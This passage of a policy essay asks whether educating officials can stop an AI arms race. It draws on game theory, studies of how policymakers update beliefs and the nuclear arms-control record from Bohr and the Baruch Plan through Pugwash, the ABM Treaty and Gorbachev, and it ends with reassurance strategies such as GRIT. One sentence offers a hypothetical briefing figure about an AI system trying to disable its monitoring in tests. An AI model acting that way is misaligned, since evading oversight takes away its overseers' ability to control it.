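Even a small effect can matter to a government close to its limit. In the worked game, when the chance of disaster is 50 percent, a government races if it puts the chance that its rival will race above one in three. If a feeling of power raised that estimate from 30 to 35 percent, the government would race too.

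This is a problem for the common argument that a country should first build a comfortable lead in AI and then use it to slow down. A lead makes slowing down less risky, but if Pomeroy is right, leaders who have one may see more threats than before and be more confident that they are right. The weaker side's assurances would then have the least effect on the government that could most safely accept them. Pomeroy is most worried about the case in which both the United States and China believe they are ahead.

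So it is probably better to reassure a leading state before its lead becomes large, with evidence its own experts can check. Leaders who trust their instincts are unlikely to respond to a general appeal for understanding. Pomeroy also found that Americans under time pressure saw China as more threatening in a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan, which adds to the case for slower decisions.

### Whether officials learn from evidence

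The best evidence that teaching leaders can change what governments do comes from Brazilian mayors. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments. In the first, 764 municipal officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then use lottery tickets to buy the results of a real study of such a programme. They evidently wanted the results, since they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36 on average.

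Officials who saw a study's result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it on average, and further if the study was large. About a quarter did not change their estimates. Officials showed no sign of paying more attention to good news or to results that confirmed what they already thought.

The second experiment followed 1,818 municipalities whose mayors were attending a convention. The researchers invited about half the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, which several studies had found to increase tax payments. About 38 percent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in both groups whether their municipalities were sending reminders.

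Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, because mayors who chose to attend may already have been keener on new policies. Among the uninvited municipalities, 32 percent sent reminders, and the share was about 4 percentage points higher among the invited ones. After adjusting for invited mayors who stayed away, they estimate that attending the session made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send reminders. Tax officials in the municipalities also changed their beliefs, even though only the mayors had been invited.

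Few studies of teaching measure what governments do, and a 45-minute talk is cheap. But the researchers chose a policy that is easy to adopt. Reminder letters cost little, annoy few voters and bring in money for the mayor to spend. A mayor who sends them also loses nothing if the next town doesn't, whereas a president who slows down AI development might lose a great deal if a rival doesn't do the same.

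The mayors' apparent lack of bias may not be typical either. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, mostly at events and offices of two development banks. The policymakers expected programmes to work better than the researchers did, and were more certain of it, despite knowing less about them. When participants saw new results, they gave more weight to good news than to bad, and too little weight to how uncertain the results were. The study found no significant difference in these biases between the groups, but only about a fifth of the participants were policymakers, so it could have missed a modest difference.

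In a technology race, an official who wants to press ahead will see evidence of safety as good news. Suppose the official puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent and reads two equally good studies, with estimates of 10 and 30 percent. The two should cancel out. But if the official moves halfway towards the lower estimate and only a quarter of the way towards the higher one, the result is about 19 percent when the lower is read first and about 16 percent when the higher is. With a steady supply of mixed evidence, the official will keep underestimating the danger. Nobody has shown that officials read evidence on AI in this way, but it would be easy to test.

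Teachers can reduce some of these errors by changing how they present the evidence. People in Vivalt and Coville's study made better use of information about a result's precision when they saw the number of people studied instead of a statistical range. Someone giving a briefing on an AI system might similarly report that it tried to disable its monitoring in 3 of 2,000 tests before estimating how often it would do so in use. Vivalt and Coville also cite some success with group discussion, decision aids and training in statistics.

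Senior leaders rarely read studies themselves. The policymakers Vivalt and Coville studied were mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, the kind of people who write briefings for their superiors. Teaching them may be the most practical way to reach a minister, and they often stay in government after the minister leaves.

### Leaders who studied abroad

A longer education might have a deeper effect than a briefing. Barceló (2018), in *Are Western-Educated Leaders Less Prone to Initiate Militarized Disputes?*, studied more than 900 leaders of 147 non-Western countries between 1947 and 2001. Those who had attended a university in a Western democracy were less likely to start militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war. Barceló argues that people form many of their political attitudes as young adults, so living in a Western democracy at that age shapes how they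 later see the world.

But nobody assigned these leaders to universities at random. Future leaders who went to Oxford or Harvard may have come from richer and more cosmopolitan families, and may already have been less inclined to use force before they left home. It also isn't random which graduates go on to lead a country. A country that depends on Western trade or aid may prefer a leader with a Western degree, and may also have good reasons to avoid conflict.

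Barceló tries to deal with this by adjusting for how leaders were chosen and for other parts of their background, and by comparing leaders of the same country. Comparing Indian leaders with each other, for instance, removes the effect of anything about India that stays the same, but not of things that change. If a country turns to a Western-educated leader just when its people are tired of conflict, the leader's education will appear to have caused a peace that was coming anyway.

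Even if the effect is real, it isn't clear what the leaders learned. They may have picked up liberal ideas, made friends, learned the language or discovered how strong the West was. Other early experiences seem to matter too. In data on more than 2,500 heads of state since 1875, those who had served in the armed forces but never seen combat were among the most likely to start disputes and wars. Student exchanges between rivals may be worthwhile, but they would take decades to affect the people in charge, and the race to build advanced AI may not last that long.

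### Exercises for officials

Role-playing exercises are meant to give officials some experience of a technology race in an afternoon. In Intelligence Rising, which grew out of research at the University of Cambridge, participants play governments and AI companies. They choose which technologies to develop and how much to spend on safety, then deal with the crises that follow. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues describe what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races tended to be destabilising, and players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them hold.

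These observations show what people did during a game, but not whether they changed their minds, let alone whether any official later gave different advice. Facilitators who designed an exercise to show the dangers of racing may also notice those dangers more than anything else. Players can learn the wrong lesson too. Someone who loses because a rival broke an agreement may go back to work more determined to race.

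An organiser could find out by copying the Brazilian experiment. If more officials apply than there are places, the organiser can choose at random who plays this year and who plays next year, and ask both groups the same questions six months later. Some of the questions should be about decisions, such as how to divide a fixed budget between safety testing and faster development.

The main obstacle is the number of participants. An organiser would need about 360 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 32 to 42 percent in the share of officials who support a measure, and few exercises will ever reach that many. Asking the same people for numerical estimates before and after an exercise can reveal smaller changes with fewer participants. Organisers of different exercises could also agree on common questions and pool their results.

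### Leaders who understand the danger and race anyway

Isoroku Yamamoto studied at Harvard and later served as Japan's naval attaché in Washington. He knew enough about American industry to warn his government that Japan could not expect to win a long war against the United States. When the government moved towards war anyway, Yamamoto planned the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The main objection to teaching leaders is that they may already understand the risks but compete anyway, because voters, investors or colleagues can punish them for holding back and rivals can take advantage of it. In July 2007, as the American housing market was failing, Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that things would get complicated when the money dried up, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He resigned four months later, after huge losses. Teaching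 him about financial risk would probably not have helped, because a bank that stopped lending early would have lost business to its competitors, and its chief executive might have lost his job.

In the worked game, even a little pressure of this kind can discourage restraint. Suppose the leader shares the country's payoffs, such as 6 for mutual restraint, but also personally loses *c* by holding back. At a 50 percent chance of disaster, the trust required for restraint rises from two-thirds to (2 + *c*)/3, which reaches complete certainty when *c* is 1.

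| Leader's personal price for holding back | Trust in the rival required |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (voters reward restraint) | 50% |
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 1 | 100% |

Once the penalty for restraint is above 1, no amount of trust is enough to make the leader choose it. The leader then faces a prisoner's dilemma, even though the country is still in a stag hunt. Teaching the leader more about the rival can't fix that, but teaching voters might, since the first row shows that even a small reward for restraint makes it considerably easier.

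*Reelection and Renegotiation* (2018) models a government that negotiates an agreement knowing that it may soon lose office and that its successor will start from whatever it has signed. The threat of electoral defeat can make an agreement easier to reach or prevent one, depending on how much the goals of the two governments and the voters differ. A hawkish leader may even have a reason to reject a deal that would benefit both countries, because voters who expect a hawk to bargain harder after the election have more reason to keep the hawk if the dispute is still open.

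Political competition at home may also make politicians less scrupulous. In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, the political scientist Curtis Bram found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power, given the chance. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. The experiments were about parties, not foreign rivals, but they give little reason to hope that experienced politicians will be less competitive than ordinary people.

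However, leaders can be wrong about what voters will punish. Green Queen's *Study*, a news report on research into support for climate action, says that delegates to the UN Environment Assembly underestimated public support about as much as the general public did, despite their greater expertise. Politicians who cite voters to justify an AI race may be making the same mistake, since Americans often choose caution in polls.

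If leaders are mistaken about what voters would support, a good poll may do more to correct them than another briefing on the danger. The poll has to specify what the rival does, because politicians will rightly ignore support that would vanish at the first bad headline. Leaders can also make a concession less politically damaging by presenting it well at home. But where voters or investors really would punish restraint, it is they who need teaching. The alternative is a rule that binds every competitor, so that no company head has to explain to shareholders why theirs was the only firm to slow down.

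## Working through scientists: the record with nuclear weapons

The physicists who built the atomic bomb tried both remedies, teaching voters about the danger and proposing a rule to bind every country. Scientists kept trying to educate governments for more than forty years, so the nuclear case is the longest test of education as a way out of a race.

There is no comparison case that shows what would have happened without the scientists' efforts. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, treat the early years as a single observation that one large shock could have changed, so they look at how decision makers responded to information at each step rather than judging only by the outcome. The same caution applies to the later decades, because a treaty that followed an effort to educate decision makers may have had other causes.

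### Appeals before Hiroshima

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined the Allied bomb project in 1943 after escaping from occupied Denmark. He expected an arms race after the war, and thought the best time to prevent it was before anyone had used the bomb, while the Soviet Union was still an ally. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell Moscow about the project and open talks on controlling atomic energy. In his memorandum to President Roosevelt, he called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain who would inspect what, or what would happen to existing bombs.

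Bohr put his case to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. Churchill came to think him "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impact, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he had mainly made the president think that Bohr might be a security risk. In September, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr investigated.

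It is hard to say what openness would have achieved. Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project, so an official announcement would have revealed little. It might have reassured Stalin about his allies, or it might have had no effect because he already knew. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr knew openness would be out of character for the Soviet Union and wanted to consult it early for that reason. Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) later argued that only "full mutual openness" could create confidence between nations. By then the Soviet Union had its own bomb, and the Korean War began about two weeks after the letter.

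Scientists at the University of Chicago tried a different appeal in June 1945. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) advised the American government against a surprise atomic attack on Japan because they feared it would start an unlimited arms race and ruin the chances of an international agreement. They correctly forecast that other countries might have bombs within ten years; the Soviet Union tested one after four. But a government committee had decided ten days earlier in favour of using the bomb without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). A panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, then advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, so the government had experts on both sides and could choose which to believe.

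### The campaign of 1945 to 1947

After Hiroshima, the scientists could speak in public. About thirty of them went to Washington in the last months of 1945, where they lobbied Congress and gave interviews and radio talks. They argued that America had no lasting secret to protect, that no defence against the bomb would work, and that only international control could prevent an arms race.

Polls suggest that people accepted the facts more readily than the remedy. In September 1945, before most of the campaign, about 90 percent of Americans thought the United States could not keep the secret for long, yet about 70 percent did not want to share it. In October, 67 percent liked the idea of the major countries agreeing never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 percent supported international control through the UN Security Council, which would have required giving something up.

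The scientists did win in Congress, which put American atomic energy under a civilian commission in August 1946. The armed forces had backed an earlier bill that would have given them more control. But the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, thinks scientists spent far more energy on this fight than on analysing American plans for international control. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 also made sharing anything look dangerous. Rumours of a congressional investigation into their colleagues made even some scientists less enthusiastic.

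Officials also thought little of the scientists' political judgement. George Kennan, a leading State Department expert on the Soviet Union, found them "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". President Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after their first private meeting and kept him away from policy.

### Two plans for international control

The scientists had more influence on a small committee. In January 1946 the State Department asked a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study international control. Oppenheimer taught the group's consultants how atomic energy worked and drafted much of their report, which they finished in March.

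The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail, because the same mines and plants can supply a power station or a bomb. They proposed a UN authority that would own all uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that if the agreement collapsed, no country would be far ahead. In the stag hunt, a country that held back while its rival raced would then lose less, so each side would need less trust to cooperate. However, part of the design relied on Oppenheimer's mistaken belief that adding another isotope could make reactor fuel useless for bombs.

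Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, says the Acheson-Lilienthal report left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added swift punishment for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto. He presented his plan in June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented another.

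| | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of resources, including Soviet uranium | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up in later stages | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Violations | Swift punishment, with no veto | Punishment under each country's own laws, and the veto remains |

The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote meant little because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council.

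### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Misunderstanding was common. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and industry to build a bomb soon, and secrecy rules kept better-informed scientists from challenging him. American military planners knew so little about their own arsenal that a January 1946 plan called for 196 bombs, though the country had about seven at the end of that year. Baruch made the veto his main issue, although critics pointed out that no veto could stop other countries from going to war with a violator. If American leaders had expected their monopoly to last only four years, they might have offered more to prevent a race.

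But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, well before either plan existed. According to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned in October 1946 that the Soviet position was weak because the country seemed to oppose all verification. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. Skobeltsyn's advice had probably changed the Soviet Union's stated position, but its work on the bomb continued.

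Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Stalin wanted a bomb whatever Truman did, he was in a prisoner's dilemma. If he wanted one because Truman would keep his, he may have been in a stag hunt, but he had judged Truman correctly. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) also concludes that Truman and Baruch would not compromise. In either case, a better understanding of American intentions would not have reassured Stalin.

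The order of the steps was a further obstacle. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the Baruch Plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards, its uranium supplies and the state of its research, before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before it could be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't building any. Inspection was just as difficult, because visits thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have shown the Americans what to attack in a war. Each government could have fully understood the other's objection and still refused to agree.

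Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and doubt that better-informed policymaking would have prevented it. That seems right. Misunderstanding made the negotiations worse, but even without it the two governments would have disagreed about who should give something up first. There is less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, so we can't rule out that Stalin would have considered a more generous offer.

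### Pugwash and the 1963 test ban

The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) called on scientists to meet and assess the dangers of nuclear war. Two years later, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War did so in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences that followed are a classic example of unofficial dialogue and the model for some of today's dialogues on AI. Participants spoke only for themselves, but many also advised their governments.

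For years, governments could not agree on a ban on nuclear tests because underground explosions can look like earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union thought the visits would be used for spying. At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic recording stations, or "black boxes", to reduce the need for visits. In December, Khrushchev offered to accept three stations and two or three inspections a year.

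Ideas rarely pass so visibly from an unofficial meeting to a head of government, but this one did not lead to an agreement. Unofficial contacts can create misunderstandings as well as remove them. Khrushchev had apparently gathered from private conversations with Americans that three inspections would be enough, and he felt cheated when the United States wanted at least seven.

The treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests only in the air, in space and under water. Some scientists had helped to keep underground tests out of the treaty. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that American opponents of a full ban made exaggerated claims that the Soviet Union could weaken an explosion's seismic signal 300-fold by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern.

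The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but didn't stop the development of new weapons. Well over half of all American and Soviet nuclear tests took place after it, nearly all underground. The Cuban missile crisis and Kennedy's conciliatory steps in 1963 probably did more than Pugwash to bring about the treaty. Scientists also contributed by measuring fallout in milk and children's teeth, and their findings alarmed parents. Governments could respond to that alarm by moving tests underground, without giving up any weapon they wanted.

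Pugwash's influence is hard to measure. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the privacy of the conferences among the obstacles to research. Privacy allowed participants to speak freely, but it also means that historians often have to rely on participants' later accounts of their own importance.

### How missile defence came to look dangerous

A better case for education is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defences against each other's missiles. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the treaty to an American "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy they want to promote. In the 1950s and 1960s, its physicists, economists and strategists developed the idea that enemies could make war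 less likely by agreeing on which weapons to build, even if they did not disarm.

The scientists concluded that defending cities could make everyone less safe. Suppose a country thinks it must be able to land 200 warheads on its enemy to deter an attack. If the enemy has no defence, 200 surviving warheads are enough. If the enemy builds a shield that stops 80 percent of them, the country needs 1,000. The shield gives the country a reason to build 800 more warheads, which the enemy then has to worry about.

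Soviet leaders did not accept this at first. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, explained the argument to Premier Alexei Kosygin in June 1967, Kosygin replied indignantly that defence was moral and attack was immoral. Five years later his government signed a treaty that limited each side to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece.

Adler explains the change as a kind of evolution. American experts produced competing ideas, the American government selected some as the basis for negotiations, and those ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. Pugwash was one route. American scientists had presented the case against missile defence at a conference in India in January 1964, and a smaller group of Americans and Soviets kept discussing arms control. Kubbig (1998) describes the Pugwash scientists as icebreakers, though with clear limitations.

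Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds. Their own system around Moscow worked poorly, and the US Senate had narrowly approved a more advanced American one in 1969, so a treaty would end a contest they might lose. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the unofficial talks, if they had any effect, made Soviet negotiators willing to propose extensive limits and keen to reach an agreement. But it finds that the talks weren't necessary for the treaty, since bargaining might have led the two governments to it anyway.

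Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, because a government that sees a rival's missile defense as harmless has no urgent reason to limit it. Soviet leaders must have come to see an American missile defense as a threat. The scientists may have taught them this, or the prospect of facing such a defense may have been enough to convince them.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. It limited missile defences because they were expected to fuel competition in offensive weapons, but that competition continued. The United States and the Soviet Union both put several warheads on each missile, and the Soviet stockpile more than doubled between 1972 and the mid-1980s.

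### The scientists around Gorbachev

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to use space-based weapons to defend the United States against missiles. The Soviet physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev set up a committee that studied the plan and compared findings with American scientists. The committee advised the Soviet Union not to build a similar system, because countermeasures would cost much less. Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power three months later.

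In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista draws on Russian archives and interviews to argue that contacts like these sometimes played a crucial role by bringing information and ideas into a closed society and strengthening the case for moderate responses over hard-line ones.

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt through 1986, although the United States kept testing. In May 1986 Velikhov agreed with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to place seismic stations around the main Soviet test site. American seismologists arrived in July. The Soviet Union had resisted this kind of access for decades, but Velikhov got the government's permission over a weekend.

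The House of Representatives was impressed, and in August 1986 it voted to halt all but the smallest American tests if the Soviet Union did the same. But Reagan was not interested, and the measure's supporters needed six more years to find enough votes in the Senate. The Americans had to persuade most of Congress. The Soviet route was faster because Velikhov had to persuade only one leader, but it depended heavily on who that leader was.

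Velikhov and Sagdeev had much the same expertise in 1983 as in 1985, but policy changed only after Gorbachev took over. He wanted to reform the Soviet economy and spend less on weapons, so he may have listened to scientists who gave him technical reasons for what he already wanted. Many observers consider the activists' influence negligible and give Reagan sole credit for ending the Cold War, according to the publisher's description of Evangelista's book.

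Still, technical advice can change what a leader thinks is safe to concede. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev refused to agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan confined missile defence research to the laboratory. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, argued at a forum in Moscow that cuts should not wait for limits on missile defence, because the defences would not work against a serious opponent. Two weeks later Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on medium-range missiles, which he and Reagan signed in December. Some of Gorbachev's political advisers also favoured a separate agreement, so he might have made the offer without Sakharov. But Sakharov's argument was unusual and useful because it made a rival's weapon less frightening.

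Visits did something similar for Americans. The Pentagon had claimed that a Soviet site at Sary Shagan was part of a secret programme like Reagan's. An American delegation that went there in 1989 found only low-powered lasers, and the operators said they had not even managed to detect a reflection from a satellite fitted with a special mirror. Visitors to a disputed radar in Siberia saw that it was an early-warning station, unsuited to directing a missile defence, though its location broke the ABM Treaty. Von Hippel and colleagues conclude that demonstrations and visits attract far more attention than papers, but they took part in many of these events, so they are not neutral judges of their own importance.

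One later idea can easily be traced from a workshop to a government's actions. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, an American physicist, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that the Soviet Union could dilute uranium from unwanted warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The resulting agreement used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from roughly 20,000 warheads, and supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power over two decades. It also suited both countries, since Russia earned about $17 billion and the Cold War was over. Even so, *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* notes that many of the two countries' joint nuclear programmes from the 1990s eventually faltered.

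### Three frights in 1983

In late 1983 American leaders received three vivid lessons about nuclear war, only one of them from scientists. A group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter", ruining harvests far from any target. Soviet researchers got similar results. If they were right, a country that launched a first strike might starve even if nobody fired back.

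Gorbachev said much later that nuclear winter research had been a great stimulus to act. Reagan also mentioned in 1985 that scientists thought a nuclear war might have no winner. But that year the Pentagon told Congress that the possibility of nuclear winter supported existing American policy, including missile defence. Officials could accept that a war would be worse than they had thought and still conclude that they needed better ways to deter or block an attack. Some scientists soon predicted milder cooling, which made the warning easier to dismiss, although more recent models again point to severe effects.

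*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, drew about 100 million American viewers in November 1983. Surveys found that it hardly changed their views on defence. Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. New American missiles began arriving in West Germany a few days after the broadcast.

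That same month NATO held Able Archer, an exercise to practise the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. Some Soviet forces in Eastern Europe went on alert, though historians disagree about whether leaders in Moscow feared an attack. On 18 November Reagan wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them nobody intended to attack. In January he gave a conciliatory speech, and in his memoirs he wrote that he had been surprised to learn that Soviet leaders feared America.

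This is very close to what Herz and Jervis wanted statesmen to learn. It is less clear that Reagan learned it from Able Archer, because detailed intelligence about the Soviet alert seems to have reached him only in 1984. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had been urging more dialogue since early 1983, and Reagan had long hated nuclear weapons. Whatever he learned, he kept his missile defence plan, and the two countries agreed to cut their arsenals only after Gorbachev came to power.

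### Whether leaders listened only when it suited them

A sceptic can explain most of this record without giving education any role. In 1946 the United States expected to stay ahead and the Soviet Union was determined to catch up, so the scientists' plan failed. By 1972 both countries had reasons to limit missile defence, and by 1987 Gorbachev needed to spend less on weapons.

Meanwhile, the arsenals kept growing. The two countries had fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in the mid-1960s, and the Soviet one at about 40,000 some twenty years later. President Eisenhower understood the danger. He said there weren't enough bulldozers to clear the bodies after a nuclear war. But during his eight years in office, the American stockpile grew from about 1,000 warheads to about 20,000.

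This is strong evidence that leaders who understand a danger may go on building the weapons that cause it. But many leaders concluded that the way to avoid a nuclear war was to have enough weapons to survive an attack and strike back, and some of the experts taught this, so the continued building does not show that leaders had learned nothing. They could build thousands of warheads and still hope to avoid disaster by never using them. Restraint in use would not be enough if building the technology could itself cause the disaster, as in the worked game. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons have much less military value once a country can reliably strike back, and that they see no obvious point at which the same would be true of AI.

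The sceptic's account is also incomplete, because a leader's interests depend partly on what the leader believes. Kosygin's government came to see missile defence differently, and Gorbachev gave way once he could treat Reagan's plan as less of a threat. Self-interest also doesn't explain the particular solutions governments adopted, such as seismic stations or turning warheads into fuel. The scientists did best with leaders who already wanted to hold back but lacked a safe way to do it. To help them, the scientists needed access to the leader and a workable proposal ready. The American seismologists could reach Kazakhstan about two months after the agreement with Velikhov partly because Charles Archambeau, an expert on detecting underground tests, had already designed a network of stations for a testing halt that Reagan had refused to join.

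## Turning shared understanding into restraint that lasts

Two governments that understand the danger and want to hold back need more than each other's promises. Each has to reassure the other, through its actions, that its intentions are defensive. Each may also need a way to catch the other cheating, and its leaders have to be able to hold back without losing office.

### Steps an aggressor would not take

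The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that peaceful states can always reassure each other by first showing restraint on an issue of the right size. Restraint exposes a peaceful state and an aggressor to the same risk that the rival will take advantage. But an aggressor also gives up a chance to exploit its rival, which a peaceful state never wanted to do. So there should be some first step that only a peaceful state would take.

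Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* with a two-round game. In the second, main round, a peaceable player gets 3 (in thirds of a dollar) if both players hold back and 2 for racing alone. An aggressive player gets 2 if both hold back and 3 for racing alone. Either type gets 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by *s*, the size of the first step. Players know their own type but not their partner's.

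Suppose each player has a one-in-three chance of being peaceable. An aggressor who holds back in the first round to seem peaceable always gets *s* less than it would by racing. If its partner is peaceable, the partner will then trust it in the main round, and the aggressor will get 3 instead of 1. The average gain is 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67, so the aggressor does better by racing in the first round if *s* is larger than that.

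A peaceable player who holds back first loses *s* if the partner is aggressive and gains *s* if the partner is peaceable, an average loss of *s*/3. Earning a peaceable partner's trust is worth 0.67 to this player as well, so the risk is worth taking as long as *s* is below 2. The same calculation for lower levels of trust gives these limits:

| Chance that the partner is peaceable | Smallest step an aggressor won't fake | Largest step a peaceable player will risk |
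|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Kydd is right that the two limits never meet, however low trust is. But when trust is at 10 percent, the first step must be 20 to 25 percent as important as the main issue, and no government can measure importance that precisely.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them students, play dozens of these games with changing partners. The signals worked as Kydd expected. When the first step was smallest, fewer than 60 percent of the players who held back were peaceable, compared with nearly 85 percent when it was largest. Pairs of peaceable players did best with a medium-sized first step.

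However, peaceable pairs cooperated much less often than the model predicts. With all levels of trust combined, the share of these pairs in which both players held back in the main round peaked at just over 40 percent. It peaked at 54 percent when players knew their partner had a two-in-three chance of being peaceable. When the chance was one in three, 60 to 80 percent of peaceable pairs failed to cooperate even with moderate first steps. Prior trust therefore mattered a good deal, which is a reason to correct exaggerated fears before the first step.

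Many players were too pessimistic. When holding back was the better bet, peaceable players still raced 43 percent of the time. Those who raced also learned less from a partner's friendly first move, and guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who held back. Practice hardly changed behaviour over a session. Explaining what a first move reveals might help more, but this is untested. Some players may also have just wanted to beat their partner, regardless of their own assigned type.

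### Small steps, one after another

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a plan that required less precision, called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to reciprocate. If the rival does, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side resists firmly but remains ready to try again. No step should leave the first side unable to defend itself.

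*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reports that the arms race gave Osgood hope, because two powers that copied each other's hostile moves so promptly might also copy friendly ones. Earlier that year, the Soviet Union released airmen from an American reconnaissance plane, and President Kennedy then repeated that U-2 spy flights over Soviet territory had stopped.

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and others later tested parts of the plan in laboratory games. Players generally cooperated more when their opponent announced cooperative intentions and kept to them, and repeated conciliatory acts built trust. But the opponent was usually following the experimenters' script, so it was as cooperative as it seemed.

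Kydd's argument exposes a weakness in the plan, because an aggressor can fake small steps without losing much. Suppose a peaceable rival would take a given step 90 percent of the time and an aggressive one 60 percent of the time. A government that initially sees a one-in-three chance that its rival is peaceable should raise that estimate to 43 percent after one step and 79 percent after five, provided the rival decides on each step independently. If an aggressor decides at the start to fake the whole series, five steps reveal no more than one. The later steps therefore have to be large enough that an aggressor would lose too much by faking them.

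Supporters of GRIT often cite 1963. In a speech on 10 June, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. The two governments agreed on a hotline ten days later, signed the partial test ban in August, and in October backed a UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit. According to Russia Matters, the governments consulted informally about their reciprocal initiatives but did not verify them or negotiate them in detail. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

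The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* reports that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and it credits the speech with reducing the mistrust that had kept the two sides from pursuing common interests. An essay in The New York Review of Books instead attributes the test ban to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and to Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the expense of the arms race. Both explanations may be partly right, since a frightened leader looking for a way out would be likely to respond to a friendly gesture.

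Neither side made a concession that limited its later choices, though, and by autumn the exchange of gestures had stalled. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni blamed excessive public hopes, objections from allies such as West Germany, and the approaching American election. The events of 1963 are fair evidence that rivals will return gestures that require little sacrifice after a bad scare, but weak evidence that such gestures lead to real limits on weapons.

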